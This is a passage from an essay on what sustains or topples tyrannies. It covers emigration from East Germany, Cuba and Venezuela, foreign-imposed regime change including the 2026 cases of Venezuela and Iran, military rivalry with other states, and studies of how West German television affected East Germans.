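In May 1989 Hungary began to dismantle the fence on its border with Austria, and on 11 September it let East Germans cross freely. Thousands of others took refuge in the West German embassy in Prague, and from 30 September trains carried them west. The East German government shut its border with Czechoslovakia on 3 October. Meanwhile, people in Leipzig had begun marching every Monday. The political scientist Susanne Lohmann counts thirteen consecutive demonstrations between 25 September and 18 December, the largest with more than 300,000 people on 6 November, three days before the Wall opened. Some marchers shouted that they wanted to leave, and others shouted back that they were staying. On 7 December the government met the opposition at a "Round Table", and they soon agreed to hold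 free elections.

Hirschman (1993) revisited his theory because of these events. He had treated exit and voice mainly as alternatives, but in East Germany they had brought down a government together. The flight through Hungary was evidence that the state was losing its authority. It also pushed people who wanted to stay and reform the country to speak up before more people left.

Several other explanations fit the same dates. Clark and colleagues argue that the opening of Hungary's border gave East Germans a credible exit again, which made their protests effective. Gehlbach suggests that protest had simply become safer, since the Soviet Union had not intervened in Poland or Hungary that year and Gorbachev publicly favoured reform. He also suggests that the leaders who replaced Erich Honecker in October cared more about losing people than he had, which gave those who stayed more bargaining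 power.

Poland helps a little in choosing between these explanations. Its communist government agreed to a partly free election in June 1989 after strikes and negotiations, with no exodus comparable to East Germany's. Mass emigration was therefore not necessary for a communist regime to give up power that year, though it may have determined when East Germany's did. Moscow decided not to intervene in either country. East Germany's leaders had relied on Soviet troops, and while those troops were available, they could do without their citizens' support. In the 2017 game, this means L was low while the troops were available and rose when they were not.

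Steven Pfaff and Hyojoung Kim (2003) provide the best test within East Germany, comparing emigration with protest across its counties and municipalities. According to Gehlbach's summary, the relationship was an inverted U, with the most protest in places with moderate emigration and less where few or many people had left. A plausible explanation is that the first departures showed neighbours how widespread the discontent was, while heavier losses removed the people who would have organised protests. *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany* (Pfaff 2006) similarly treats the mass flight as an event around which isolated, discontented people could rally.

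People almost everywhere in East Germany could follow the exodus on West German television, so even a town that nobody left was exposed to it. Comparing towns therefore shows the local effect of losing neighbours but misses any effect the exodus had on the whole country at once.

### Letting opponents go

For most of its existence, the East German state also used emigration to remove opponents. Citizens needed a visa to leave legally. Officials usually refused the first application, and applicants could lose their jobs or university places, so anyone who kept applying identified himself as a determined opponent. Michel, Miller and Peters (2023), in *How Authoritarian Governments Decide Who Emigrates*, read more than 500 randomly selected application files and found that officials were significantly more likely to approve applicants who had engaged in active opposition. West Germany also paid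 the state to release more than 30,000 political prisoners.

The relief did not last. In late 1983 the government gave in to international pressure and loosened the rules, and about 65,000 more people left. In the counties that lost the most people, recorded crime fell at first, but several years later political offences rose, mostly because of illegal attempts to cross the border. Those who stayed had learned that defiance could get them a visa. An internal government report quoted by Pfaff estimated that every permitted exit produced "one or two new applicants".

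Exiles can also do more damage abroad than they could have done at home, so a ruler who lets his opponents leave takes a risk. Ruhollah Khomeini directed opposition to the Shah of Iran from Iraq and then from France, where the Shah's police could not arrest him, and returned in 1979 to take power. Some governments pursue their exiles across borders because they know this can happen.

Cuba's rulers have made it more often than most, as the approximate figures below indicate.

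| Period | How people got out | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 1959–1962 | Commercial flights to the United States, until the missile crisis | 250,000 |
| 1965–1973 | Boats from the port of Camarioca, then an agreed airlift | 300,000 |
| 1980 | Boats from the port of Mariel | 125,000 |
| 1994 | Rafts, after Fidel Castro told the coast guard to let them pass | 35,000 |
| From late 2021 | Mostly overland through Central America, after Nicaragua dropped its visa requirement | Population fell by about 1.4 million in three years |

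Cuba's Communist Party remained in power through all five waves of emigration. In August 1994 crowds rioted on the Havana seafront, and within days Castro stopped preventing people from leaving. In July 2021 Cubans held the largest protests in decades, and that November Nicaragua opened a route for emigrants. By the end of 2024, Cuba's statistics office counted fewer than 10 million residents, down from about 11.1 million three years earlier, mostly because of emigration. Emigrants also send dollars home, and the state collects many of those dollars through its own shops.

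All this fits the idea of emigration as a safety valve, but it does not show that emigration kept the Party in power. The government also imprisoned hundreds of the 2021 protesters, and the loss of working-age people has hurt the economy that supports the state. The comparison with East Germany is more informative. From 1966 until 2017 most Cubans who reached American soil could expect permanent residence, so their way out was nearly as good as an East German's in 1960. But there was no second Cuban state for Cuba to join. East Germany's claim to be a separate country depended on socialism and a guarded border, and once the border opened, its citizens could vote to join West Germany, as they did in 1990.

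Venezuela's exodus is the largest of the three. The platform that United Nations agencies use to coordinate help for Venezuelan migrants counts nearly 8 million people abroad, from a country that once had about 30 million. Their departure removed many opposition voters from the electorate, because only about 69,000 Venezuelans abroad were registered for the presidential election of July 2024. Even so, tally sheets that the opposition collected from most polling stations gave its candidate about two-thirds of the vote. The authorities declared Nicolás Maduro the winner anyway, and the army and police stood by him. Mass emigration had not silenced the opposition or removed the government. Maduro lost power only when American forces seized him in January 2026, and his vice-president then took over.

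In the 2017 game's terms, Maduro's government was closer to the kind that can ignore its citizens, because it relied largely on oil and the loyalty of its security forces. It could stay in office without most of the people who left, even if the country needed them badly.

### Where emigrants go

Individual cases support either side, so comparisons across many countries are useful. These comparisons are difficult because an economic crisis can cause both emigration and a change of regime, and because governments set their own exit rules. To address this, Miller and Peters (2018), in *Restraining the Huddled Masses*, used half a century of data on migration between pairs of countries. They used each country's geography and its social and economic conditions to calculate how many people it would be expected to lose and where those people would go. They then compared this expected emigration,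 rather than the actual flow, with what happened to the regime.

Countries whose emigrants would go disproportionately to democracies were more likely to democratise. When people were expected to leave mainly for economic reasons, more emigration predicted that the autocracy would survive. Miller and Peters attribute the second result to the investment, trade and remittances that emigration brings, and to the more loyal population that remains. Autocrats seem to act as though they understand both effects, since they restrict emigration more when it would lead to democracies and less when people leave to earn money. In the V-Dem dataset, which scores countries on many features of government, 79% of present-day autocracies restrict foreign travel or emigration in some way, compared with 4% of democracies.

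The results are persuasive about which regimes should fear emigration, but they are weaker evidence about why. A country whose people would naturally go to democracies is often close to those democracies, trades with them and receives their broadcasts. Some of the apparent effect of emigration may therefore come from having democratic neighbours, and a government could not remove that part by closing the border.

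Evidence that emigration strengthens those who stay comes from a freer country, Sweden. Karadja and Prawitz (2019), in *Exit, Voice and Political Change*, studied municipalities that lost people to the United States in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Poverty or discontent may have caused both emigration and protest, so simply comparing places with more and less emigration would not show whether emigration caused protest. Karadja and Prawitz instead used the severe frosts of 1864–1867, which ruined harvests and set off the first wave of departures. Frost pushed more people abroad where an emigration port was close, and these early emigrants drew others after them for decades. This allowed a comparison of places where emigration differed because of weather and distance to a port.

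They found that emigration raised labour movement membership, strike participation, voter turnout and welfare spending. It also made municipalities more likely to adopt more inclusive political institutions. Uppsala University's *Emigration also affects those who stay behind* suggests that the chance of a job in America strengthened workers' bargaining position with Swedish employers, so more of them organised despite the risks. In Gehlbach's model, losses that hurt the employer (a lower q_L) encourage organising, but a better life abroad for the worker (a higher q_C) discourages it.

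The Swedish result may not hold. Per Pettersson-Lidbom (2022) objected that the method works only if emigration was the only way frost near a port affected later politics. He argued that the study did not account for people who moved within Sweden, did not control adequately for other differences between the places, and measured emigration with error. In the published version of his comment, he concludes that the findings are not robust to better control variables, valid statistical inference or a more suitable measure of emigration (Stockholm University, *Per Pettersson Lidbom publishes in Journal of Comments and Replications in Economics*, 2022).

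Even if Karadja and Prawitz are right, Sweden is a limited guide to how emigration affects a tyranny. Swedish workers took risks when they organised, but they could form unions, and no secret police watched them. Emigration may have strengthened their voice because they already had one.

### What would change if no one could leave

The most certain harm from closing every exit would be to the people who would have escaped. Hirschman knew this from experience, having left Germany in 1933 as a young man of Jewish descent. Heins (2020) quotes his later recollection that the young people who emigrated left behind a badly weakened Jewish community, and that he might have carried repressed guilt about this. He considered the guilt "intellectually absurd", since neither those who left nor those who stayed could have protested effectively. Emigration did nothing to shorten Hitler's rule, but it saved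 many lives.

Refuge has always depended on another government's consent. In 1939 Cuba and the United States turned away most of the more than 900 passengers, nearly all Jewish refugees, aboard the liner *St. Louis*. The ship returned to Europe, where more than 250 of them later died. A worldwide tyranny would permanently leave everyone without refuge. That loss would be just as real if emigration had never weakened a regime. The 2.7 million people who left East Germany before the Wall were better able to choose their lives, whether or not their leaving affected its government.

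Whether the loss of exit would lengthen or shorten the tyranny is much less certain. A worldwide regime would never face an exodus like East Germany's in 1989, and its opponents could not organise abroad as Khomeini did. But it also could not expel its critics, and emigrants would not be sending home wages that kept their families quiet. Its most determined opponents would stay, and it would have to imprison, kill or tolerate them.

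The record of communist regimes allows a rough estimate of how much the loss of exit could prolong a tyranny. At their collapse rate of about 1.4% a year, a regime has a 23% chance of lasting a century. If emigration was decisive only in East Germany, removing it leaves nine of the ten collapses, which lowers the yearly rate to 1.3% and raises the chance to 27%. On the more generous assumption that the governments of Czechoslovakia, Bulgaria and Romania fell only because East Germany's had, six collapses remain, the yearly rate is 0.87% and the chance is 42%. That is a substantial increase, but far short of permanence. The estimate also assumes that closing off exit would create no new dangers for the regime, such as opponents who would otherwise have left.

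How those trapped opponents would fare depends mostly on how hard it is to organise. In the illustrative version of Gehlbach's game, people with no exit still won 0.45 when the cost of organising was set at 0.3, but they got nothing when it was 0.5. An ordinary dictatorship that closed its borders might only create a larger and angrier opposition. A totalitarian one has already made opposition ruinous for its subjects, who often have no option left but escape. Closing the last exit would therefore hurt people most under totalitarian rule, the kind that Caplan and Somin fear.

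## Defeat in war and military rivalry

Most Cambodians had no way to escape the Khmer Rouge, and the Vietnamese army ended its rule in January 1979. When people can neither leave nor protest, rescue from abroad may be their only hope, which is why Somin gives it so much weight. Other states can also threaten a tyranny without invading it. If they compete successfully enough, its rulers may have to govern differently to keep up.

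### Regimes that lost a war

Five defeats account for most of the examples that writers on this subject use.

| Regime | How the war began | Who removed the regime | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fascist Italy | Italy joined Hitler's war in 1940 | The king and senior Fascists, then Allied armies | A democratic republic |
| Nazi Germany | Germany invaded Poland in 1939 | Allied armies | Democracy in the west, communist dictatorship in the east |
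| Imperial Japan | Japan invaded China, then attacked American and British territory in 1941 | The United States, which occupied Japan after its surrender | Democracy, with the same emperor on the throne |
| Khmer Rouge Cambodia | Its troops raided Vietnamese border villages | Vietnam | A less murderous communist government, and civil war into the 1990s |
| Idi Amin's Uganda | Its army seized Tanzanian territory in 1978 | Tanzania, with Ugandan exiles | A disputed election in 1980, then civil war |

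All five regimes had attacked other countries first. Hitler persecuted German Jews for six years before the war, and nobody invaded to stop him. No foreign army tried to overthrow Stalin or Mao for killing millions of their own subjects. Foreign powers have therefore punished aggression fairly reliably, but they have usually left alone tyrants who kept their armies at home. Libya in 2011 is one of the few exceptions, since NATO intervened after Muammar Qaddafi turned his forces on a domestic uprising.

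The government a defeated country gets depends on who defeats it, and the victors weren't always free countries. Tanzania and Vietnam were one-party states, and the Soviet army that helped destroy Nazism then set up the communist government in East Germany.

### How often foreign removal happens, and what comes after

Political scientists call these events foreign-imposed regime change. Under the usual definition, from Alexander Downes and Jonathan Monten, one state's government uses force or coercion to remove the effective leader of another state, which remains formally sovereign. Peceny (2014), in *Article Review 26*, counts 107 cases in their data from 1821 to 2003. Al Majalla's *American-led regime change is usually disastrous* reports a later tally by Downes of about 120 cases between 1816 and 2011, or about one every 20 months. The United States carried out nearly a third of them.

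These totals include elected leaders as well as tyrants, and they include coups that foreign governments sponsored. The United States overthrew Guatemala's democratic government in 1954, and the tally counts each of the three Guatemalan leaders it ousted that year separately. Foreign powers have also installed dictators. In 1940, Stalin used threats of invasion to oust the leaders of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. A world without foreign powers would therefore lose a source of new autocracies as well as a means of removing them.

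Monten and Downes's *Forced to Be Free?* examined seventy twentieth-century cases of foreign-imposed regime change to see whether democracy followed. On average, these countries gained little democracy compared with similar countries that had no imposed change, and they were no more likely to become consolidated democracies. It made no difference whether the intervening state was a democracy. *Why Foreign-Imposed Regime Change Is Rarely a Path to Democracy* (2013), a policy brief on the research, reports that removing a leader while leaving his institutions in place works worst. Leaders installed this way often lack support at home, depend on the foreign power and are unwilling to risk a free election.

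Foreign intervention was more likely to produce democracy when the intervening state built new institutions, for example by sponsoring elections, and the country was already fairly rich and homogeneous, with some experience of representative government. West Germany and Japan had industrial economies and little ethnic division. France, Belgium and the Netherlands became democratic again after 1945, but there the Allies were restoring democratic rule that Germany had interrupted. Poor and weak states are the easiest to invade and the least likely to become democratic afterwards. By 2013, after a decade of war and more than 100,000 civilian deaths, Iraq was barely more democratic than it had been under Saddam Hussein.

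Peceny accepts most of this but thinks the choice of cases may leave out some successes. Across all 6,618 cases, efforts to build democratic institutions had a strong positive association with democracy. The association was weak, and significant only at the 10% level, when Downes and Monten compared otherwise similar countries. Peceny agrees that the second comparison deserves more weight. But the definition requires a foreign power to depose the incumbent, so it excludes the Dayton Accords, which ended the Bosnian war, and American pressure on El Salvador's government in the 1980s. It also excludes failed attempts to overthrow governments, and including those would pull the results the other way. He suspects the omissions would roughly cancel out.

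Civil war is common after foreign-imposed regime change. Al Majalla reports Downes's finding that a third of imposed changes were followed by civil war within ten years, while his earlier essay *Regime Change Doesn't Work*, published by Bunk, put the share at more than 40%. Neither figure alone shows that intervention caused the wars, because unstable countries attract intervention and the fighting is sometimes part of the removal itself. In Hungary in 1919, a Romanian invasion unseated Béla Kun's communist government, and his successor's "White Terror" killed about 5,000 people. A 2021 Responsible Statecraft review of Downes's book *Catastrophic Success* says he found that imposed change does make civil war more likely, and that replacing one leader with another is both the most common type and the most dangerous.

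A count of democracies leaves out cases where defeat replaced a dictatorship with a much less deadly one. The Khmer Rouge killed well over a million people in less than four years. The government that Vietnam installed after defeating it was another dictatorship, but most Cambodians were far safer under it. Losing the possibility of foreign defeat would matter most in rare cases like this, where almost any successor would be an improvement.

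### Maduro and Khamenei

No foreign power removed a ruler in 2025, though Israel's air campaign against Iran that June killed several senior officials. Late that year, as American warships gathered off Venezuela, *The Regime Change Temptation in Venezuela*, by Downes and O'Rourke, reviewed the ways Washington might overthrow Nicolás Maduro. Lindsey O'Rourke had studied 64 covert American attempts at regime change during the Cold War, and backing foreign dissidents had worked in only about a tenth of the cases where Washington tried it. Threats had succeeded only against tiny or nearly defenceless states. The United States had never ousted a foreign leader through airpower alone, and an invasion of Venezuela would need at least 50,000 troops. Nearly half of the leaders installed by foreign powers were later removed by force.

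American forces instead seized Maduro in a raid on Caracas on 3 January 2026. The Supreme Court appointed his deputy, Delcy Rodríguez, acting president for 90 days, and the defence minister endorsed the ruling, according to CBS News' *Venezuela's military recognizes Vice President Delcy Rodriguez as acting leader*. Rodríguez had overseen much of the oil economy and the feared intelligence service.

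Rodríguez was still in office almost ten months later. MercoPress' *Soy la persona adecuada* (2026) reported on 29 October that she had promised elections without giving a date. The opposition leader María Corina Machado had returned to the country that week, and the American State Department expected Rodríguez to vacate the presidency in 2027. Mann's *Venezuela's Leader Leaves Her Candidacy Open* (2026) reports that in November Rodríguez said she had never wished to take part in elections, then answered "I don't know" when asked about running. The regime had loosened somewhat. By her government's own figures, nearly 9,000 people had benefited from an amnesty law and more than 1,000 had been freed (Crónica, *Delcy Rodríguez presenta agenda de reformas para Venezuela*, 2026). By the autumn of 2026 the regime had outlived its ruler, though under foreign pressure, and an election in 2027 could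 still end it.

On 28 February, eight weeks after Maduro fell, American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, along with the defence minister and the commander of the Revolutionary Guards, the regime's main military force. SAIS Observer's *Levers of Power* (2026) describes Iran as having looked ready for revolution, with protests in more than 200 cities and thousands killed in the crackdown. President Trump urged Iranians to seize control of their future. Instead, on 8 March, the clerical Assembly of Experts chose Khamenei's son Mojtaba to replace him, and ABP Live's *Who Controls Iran After Khamenei?* found the Islamic Republic still in power at the end of November.

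The regime has changed, however, from rigid one-man rule to rule by a committee drawn from much the same elite. The younger Khamenei has not appeared in public since his father's death. Hindustan Times' *Iran is functioning without a supreme leader* reports that six generals and officials now take the main decisions together, with no final arbiter. Enforcement of religious rules has slackened, and some restaurants in Tehran serve wine.

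Before the strikes, RUSI, a British defence think tank, warned that regime change in Iran would mean removing a whole elite rather than one man. This also proved true of Venezuela, which commentators had considered the easier case because power there depended more on personal ties. Precise weapons and good intelligence have made it easier to reach a ruler, but the officials who would take over from him remain in place. By contrast, the regimes in Germany, Cambodia and Uganda fell to armies that occupied the capital.

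### Nuclear weapons and the rule against conquest

Even that kind of defeat had become unlikely for the largest autocracies well before 2026. Pakistani troops crossed into Indian-held Kashmir in 1999 and Ukraine occupied part of Russia's Kursk region in 2024, so Caplan's remark that no one invades a nuclear power is slightly too strong. But neither was trying to overthrow the government it attacked, and no foreign army has ever marched on the capital of a nuclear-armed state. Russia, China and North Korea together govern about 1.6 billion people, roughly a fifth of humanity, who have almost no prospect of being liberated by a foreign army. Iraq, Libya, Venezuela and Iran had no nuclear weapons when foreign powers removed their rulers. Other governments notice this, and Asia Times suggested in January 2026 that talk of foreign-led regime change might strengthen the Iranians who wanted a nuclear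 weapon.

The norm against conquest also protects tyrants. Since 1945 the United Nations Charter has forbidden states to use force against one another's territory or political independence. Most governments support this rule because it protects weak countries, but it makes no exception for cruel rulers. After Vietnam drove the Khmer Rouge from power, the General Assembly called for foreign forces to withdraw and kept seating the Khmer Rouge's representatives as Cambodia's delegation. When Saddam Hussein annexed Kuwait in 1990, a coalition authorized by the United Nations expelled his army but stopped well short of Baghdad, and he ruled for another twelve years.

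The norm forbids both taking land and removing a government, but it has restrained annexation much better. A power that can't annex a neighbour can still replace its rulers, which helps explain why so many of Downes's cases come after 1945. Even the ban on annexation now looks weaker. Russia claimed Crimea in 2014 and four more Ukrainian regions in 2022, and in October 2026 Trump proposed that Venezuela become the 51st American state. If the norm keeps weakening, small autocracies will have more to fear from invasion, but nuclear-armed ones will still be fairly safe.

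Immunity to invasion would therefore give a worldwide tyranny little advantage over today's governments in Beijing and Moscow. People in small, weak countries would lose more than people in China or Russia, since an outside army could in principle rescue them today.

A regime with nuclear weapons can still lose a war abroad. Greece's military rulers backed a coup in Cyprus in July 1974, Turkey invaded the island, and the junta collapsed within days. Argentina's junta seized the Falkland Islands in April 1982 and lost them to Britain in June. Argentina's president resigned that month, and voters elected a civilian government the next year. Neither victor invaded the loser's mainland, but defeat had discredited both juntas with their own officers and public, and it could discredit a nuclear state's rulers in the same way. A world regime would have no foreign wars to lose, although it might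 still fail to put down a rebellion.

### Keeping up with a rival

Rulers who fear defeat may reform to avoid it. Prussia began to abolish serfdom in 1807, a year after Napoleon had crushed its army. Russia freed its serfs in 1861, five years after losing the Crimean War, partly because a backward country could not support a modern army. A ruler who needs engineers has to educate people, and one who needs foreign machines has to trade for them. In a passage of Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* reproduced by Econlib, Goldstein argues that while wars could be won or lost, "no ruling class could be completely irresponsible", because false beliefs about the world would eventually lead to defeat. Once war stops being dangerous, he argues, rulers can deny or disregard whatever facts they like.

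The late Soviet Union is the most important example and the most disputed. Western estimates from the 1980s put its military spending at roughly 15% of national output, against about 6% in the United States, which had a much larger economy. Some Soviet commanders were by then warning that their forces were falling behind in electronics. Gorbachev began his rule in 1985 with a drive to modernise industry and soon sought arms agreements that would let him cut military spending.

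The political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth, in a 2000 article in *International Security*, gave most weight to this burden. They argued that relative economic decline had made the old foreign policy too expensive, which gave the Soviet leadership strong material reasons to retreat from the Cold War. Archie Brown, the British historian of Soviet politics, puts Gorbachev himself at the centre. He holds that the other plausible candidates in 1985 would not have attempted anything like Gorbachev's reforms and could have kept the system going for years. Vladislav Zubok's *Collapse* (2021) blames the reforms themselves, which wrecked the state's finances and broke up its chain of command. Opinión Global's *The Trouble With Regime Change* credits NATO's solidarity and the example of American economic and military superiority, but gives more weight to forces inside the country.

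The timing favours the internal explanations. The Soviet Union had carried a heavy military burden since at least the 1960s, and Leonid Brezhnev's government bore it for eighteen years without serious reform. The rivalry can explain why the old course looked costly by 1985, but not why Gorbachev acted on that when his predecessors had not. Arms cuts and industrial modernisation were direct responses to the competition, but freer speech and contested elections, which did more to bring down the Party, did nothing to match American weapons. It is plausible that the competition led to these political reforms indirectly, because Gorbachev opened up politics when officials obstructed his economic plans. Even so, the rivalry would be only one cause among several. Caplan himself, on Econlib, thinks Gorbachev did not realise how dangerous his reforms were until only mass murder could have saved the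 Party's power.

Rivalry has also made regimes more brutal. In February 1931 Stalin told Soviet industrial managers that their country was fifty to a hundred years behind the advanced nations and had ten years to catch up or be crushed. He used that deadline to justify forced industrialisation. To pay for it, his government took grain from the peasants, which contributed to a famine that killed millions. North Korea's rulers responded to a much richer enemy by building nuclear weapons instead of reforming. China has educated its people and opened its trade, partly to compete, but has kept one-party rule.

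Military competition pushes rulers to do whatever strengthens the state, which is sometimes also good for their subjects. A world regime would lose this incentive to educate and trade, and it would also lose the excuse for forced industrialization like Stalin's. Which loss mattered more would depend on whether its rulers already felt secure, as Brezhnev did, or were in a hurry to remake society, as Stalin was.

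### Enemies that keep a regime in power

Orwell's superstates gain from having enemies. Goldstein's book says that as long as they stay in conflict "they prop one another up, like three sheaves of corn". Caplan agrees about foreign enemies but rejects the book's claim that poverty keeps people obedient.

*Revolution and Dictatorship* (2022), by the political scientists Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way, uses historical evidence to explain why regimes born in violent social revolutions, such as those of the Soviet Union, China, Cuba and Iran, last so much longer than other autocracies. It argues that revolutionaries provoke civil war or foreign attack by attacking powerful interests at home and abroad. These conflicts would destroy many new regimes. Those that survive have leaders who have learned to stick together, an army and police that the ruling party built itself, and few independent institutions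 left to organise against them. This protects them against coups, splits in the leadership and mass protest. In Iran, for example, the Revolutionary Guards grew into a major force during the war that Iraq began in 1980, and their commanders still dominate the government.

The argument that conflict makes regimes last has a selection problem, because a list of long-lived regimes leaves out those that war destroyed. The Khmer Rouge, a revolutionary regime, provoked a war with Vietnam and lost power in less than four years. So conflict with outsiders raises the risk of early collapse but lowers the later risk for regimes that survive it. A world regime that came to power by winning a world war might already have this lower risk, and its cohesion would last at least as long as its veterans did. If it grew instead out of a peaceful institution, as Somin fears, it would have no such veterans and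 no foreign enemy to fight, so it could not gain new ones.

Foreign enemies also help regimes from day to day. Downes and O'Rourke point out that armies are unlikely to mount a coup while fighting a foreign power, and that civilians find it hard to organise a revolt while being bombed. In a June 2026 statement quoted in Space War's *Mojtaba Khamenei*, Iran's new leader accused "the malicious enemy" of trying to sow doubt, fear and division. A column in the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo raises the possibility that wartime unity alone is holding the regime together, and that its leaders might turn on one another once the danger passes, though the columnist expects the regime's institutions to survive. Foreign hostility does not always protect a regime from unrest, since protests had spread across Iran the previous winter in spite of it.

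With no foreign states left, a worldwide tyranny would have to rely on fear of internal enemies. John Alcorn, a reader commenting on Caplan's Econlib post, observed that totalitarian regimes already do this. Early modern Europe held witch trials without having to claim that a foreign state backed the witches. But in Stalin's purges the accused commonly had to confess to spying for Germany, Japan or Britain, and internal enemies are harder to make frightening without a foreign power behind them. Rulers would also have to explain why they still had enemies after total victory.

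A dictator with dangerous neighbours needs an army strong enough to defend the country, but such an army is also strong enough to overthrow the government. A world regime would have no foreign enemies, so it could make do with police and lightly armed troops. That might reduce the risk of coups, the most common way dictators have fallen.

A typical dictatorship has about a 5% chance of falling each year, and foreign armies account for a quarter of a percentage point of that. If losing its enemies raised the remaining internal risk by one-nineteenth, from 4.75% to 5%, the regime would be no safer than before. A nuclear-armed state already faces almost no risk of foreign removal, so almost any increase in internal risk would leave it worse off. But foreign armies ended three of the six totalitarian regimes in the earlier list. If half of the risk to such regimes really came from abroad, their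 internal risk would have to double to cancel the benefit of having no foreign enemies.

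## Visible comparison with freer countries

A neighbouring country whose people plainly live better may harm a dictator without threatening to invade, though a hostile neighbour can help him by frightening his subjects. Writers on the subject describe three ways the comparison could harm him. Ordinary people learn that they could live better and blame their rulers. Potential protesters see a protest succeed elsewhere and conclude that theirs might too. Officials who travel lose confidence in the system they run. Somin gives more weight to the public and Caplan to the officials.

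Only some of the effects of outside comparison depend on a free country. A revolt in another dictatorship, or in another province of their own state, can encourage protesters. But subjects who wonder whether a better life is possible, and officials who wonder whether their system works, need to see a place that does better.

### How one person's change of mind can start a revolt

People who dislike a dictatorship usually hide their dislike while the opposition looks weak. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification, and his *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989) uses it to explain why revolutions surprise almost everyone. If everybody pretends, neither the rulers nor their subjects know how much discontent there is, and a government that looks secure can collapse after a trivial event. In an interview with Persuasion, Kuran gave the example of Lenin, who told an audience weeks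 before the revolution of February 1917 that he would never see one.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter had already pointed out in 1978 that joining a riot becomes safer as the riot grows, because the police can arrest only so many people. Each person therefore has a threshold, the number of others who must already be taking part before he will join. Living Economics' *Private Truths and Public Lies* explains how Kuran ranks people by their thresholds for revealing their dissent. The following example has six workers who would all like to strike.

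| Situation | Thresholds of the six workers | Workers who end up on strike |
|---|---|---|
| At first | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1 |
| One worker becomes slightly bolder | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 6 |
| Three others become much bolder instead | 0, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1 |

At first, the only striker is the worker who would walk out alone, because everyone else is waiting for at least two. If one of the waiting workers decides that a single striker is enough, there are two strikers, so the next worker joins, and so on until all six are on strike. In the last row, three workers have grown much bolder, but no one else walks out, because nobody will join a lone striker.

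News from abroad could also lead the first group to strike. Suppose the five who are waiting have seen a successful strike on foreign television and count it as one more striker. They now count two strikers instead of one, so all six walk out. A successful strike in another province would have the same effect.

So comparison with a freer country might make millions of people angrier and change nothing, or embolden a few people at the right moment and bring down a government. Nobody can observe thresholds in advance, so the threshold theory can be made to fit any revolution afterwards but can't be used to predict one. It also describes only how a crowd grows, and a large crowd can still be defeated. In the spring of 1989 about a million people filled the centre of Beijing, and the army cleared the streets.

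### Western television in East Germany

East Germany should be the easiest place to find an effect of comparison, because its people spoke the same language as their richer neighbours and, by the 1980s, between 85% and 90% of them regularly watched West German television. *Opium for the Masses* (Kern and Hainmueller, 2009) was the first study to test whether these broadcasts had undermined the regime, as scholars of democratisation commonly held, and it found that they had increased support for the regime.

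Kern and Hainmueller used geography to study the effect of West German television, because comparing viewers with non-viewers could mislead: people who already disliked the regime may have been keener to watch. Hills and distance kept the signal out of most of the Dresden district, which other East Germans nicknamed the "valley of the clueless". Between November 1988 and February 1989 a state youth research institute gave anonymous questionnaires to 3,564 people, mostly teenagers and young adults, in Dresden and seven other districts. In the Dresden district 64% said they never watched West German television, against 2% in the other districts. East Germans rarely moved house, and Dresden resembled the other districts in living conditions and in its 1946 vote, so Kern and Hainmueller could treat reception as almost random.

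Respondents marked their agreement with statements such as "I feel closely attached to East Germany" on a scale from 1 to 4. Watching West German television raised agreement by about 0.2 to 0.25 points. Kern and Hainmueller describe this as an 11% to 15% increase in support, which seems to treat the scale as starting at zero. On the scale as printed, the increase is 7% to 9% of the average answer. The effect is modest, but it is the opposite of the usual expectation that seeing a freer country lowers support for the regime.

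The most likely explanation is that people watched for entertainment. East Germany was short of cinemas, restaurants and clubs, and West German films helped pass the evening. Viewers' satisfaction with their leisure was 0.4 points higher on a five-point scale. They also felt slightly less attached to West Germany, perhaps because they saw its unemployment and crime, though this effect was statistically uncertain.

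People's behavior fits what they told the institute. Within the Dresden district, counties without reception had 6.0 applications to emigrate per 1,000 residents over 1985–1988, compared with 2.8 in counties with at least some reception. Local officials in the town of Weissenberg, pleading to keep an illegal satellite dish, reported that residents had become more positive about the state and had withdrawn all their applications to leave. Those officials had a strong reason to exaggerate, but reports like theirs persuaded the Politburo, which lifted almost all restrictions on private dishes in August 1988.

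The study measured what television added to what people already knew. Dresdeners knew from relatives in the West, letters, radio and neighbours' stories that West Germans were richer. A population that had never heard of a freer country would be in a different position, and no natural experiment has included one.

Meeting foreigners may matter more than watching them on television. In 1972 East Germany made it easier for West Germans to visit, with the simplest procedures in districts near the border. Stegmann (2018), in *The Effects of Across-Regime Interpersonal Contact on the Support for Authoritarian Regimes*, compared districts just inside that zone with districts just outside it. Those inside received 13.5% more visitors and had 25% more days of protest in the 1989 revolution. In March 1990 the ruling party's successor won a vote share about a tenth lower there. Every district in the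 comparison could receive West German television, so the visits had an effect beyond that of television. The two sets of districts had looked alike in the 1946 election and the 1953 uprising. Still, the effect is large for such a small difference in visits, and the simpler rules may have changed more than the number of visitors.

Western news could also discredit the regime's own news. In the weeks before the revolution, state television suppressed or distorted reports of the mass emigration. Gläßel and Paula (2020), in *Sometimes less is more*, combined weekly approval surveys of state television with the content of West German news, and found that viewers disapproved of the censorship when a Western report exposed it. Their result need not contradict Kern and Hainmueller's, because Western television could keep people content in an ordinary year and anger them in a crisis, when they badly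 wanted to know what was happening and could catch their government lying.

Anger at the censors did not measurably lead to more protest. Kern (2011), in *Foreign Media and Protest Diffusion in Authoritarian Regimes*, matched counties without West German television to similar counties with it and found no difference in how fast or how far the 1989 protests spread. University students who watched West German television were no more likely to protest. Charles Crabtree, David Darmofal and Kern repeated the test with 2,734 protest events between September 1989 and March 1990, taken largely from police and secret police records. They accounted for more than 20 differences between counties and again found no effect, as they explain in *How did West German TV affect East German protests?* (Good Authority, 2015). People on both sides at the time blamed or credited an American radio station in Berlin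 for the 1953 uprising, but Crabtree, Kern and Pfaff, in *Mass Media and the Diffusion of Collective Action in Authoritarian Regimes*, found no sign that its signal spread the revolt, and think that social ties probably did.

*Did Western Broadcasting Help Spur the East German Revolution?* (The Monkey Cage, 2011) observed that these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that pictures of a crowd lead other people to protest. The idea could still hold if people join once enough of their friends and workmates have, and barely count strangers on a screen.

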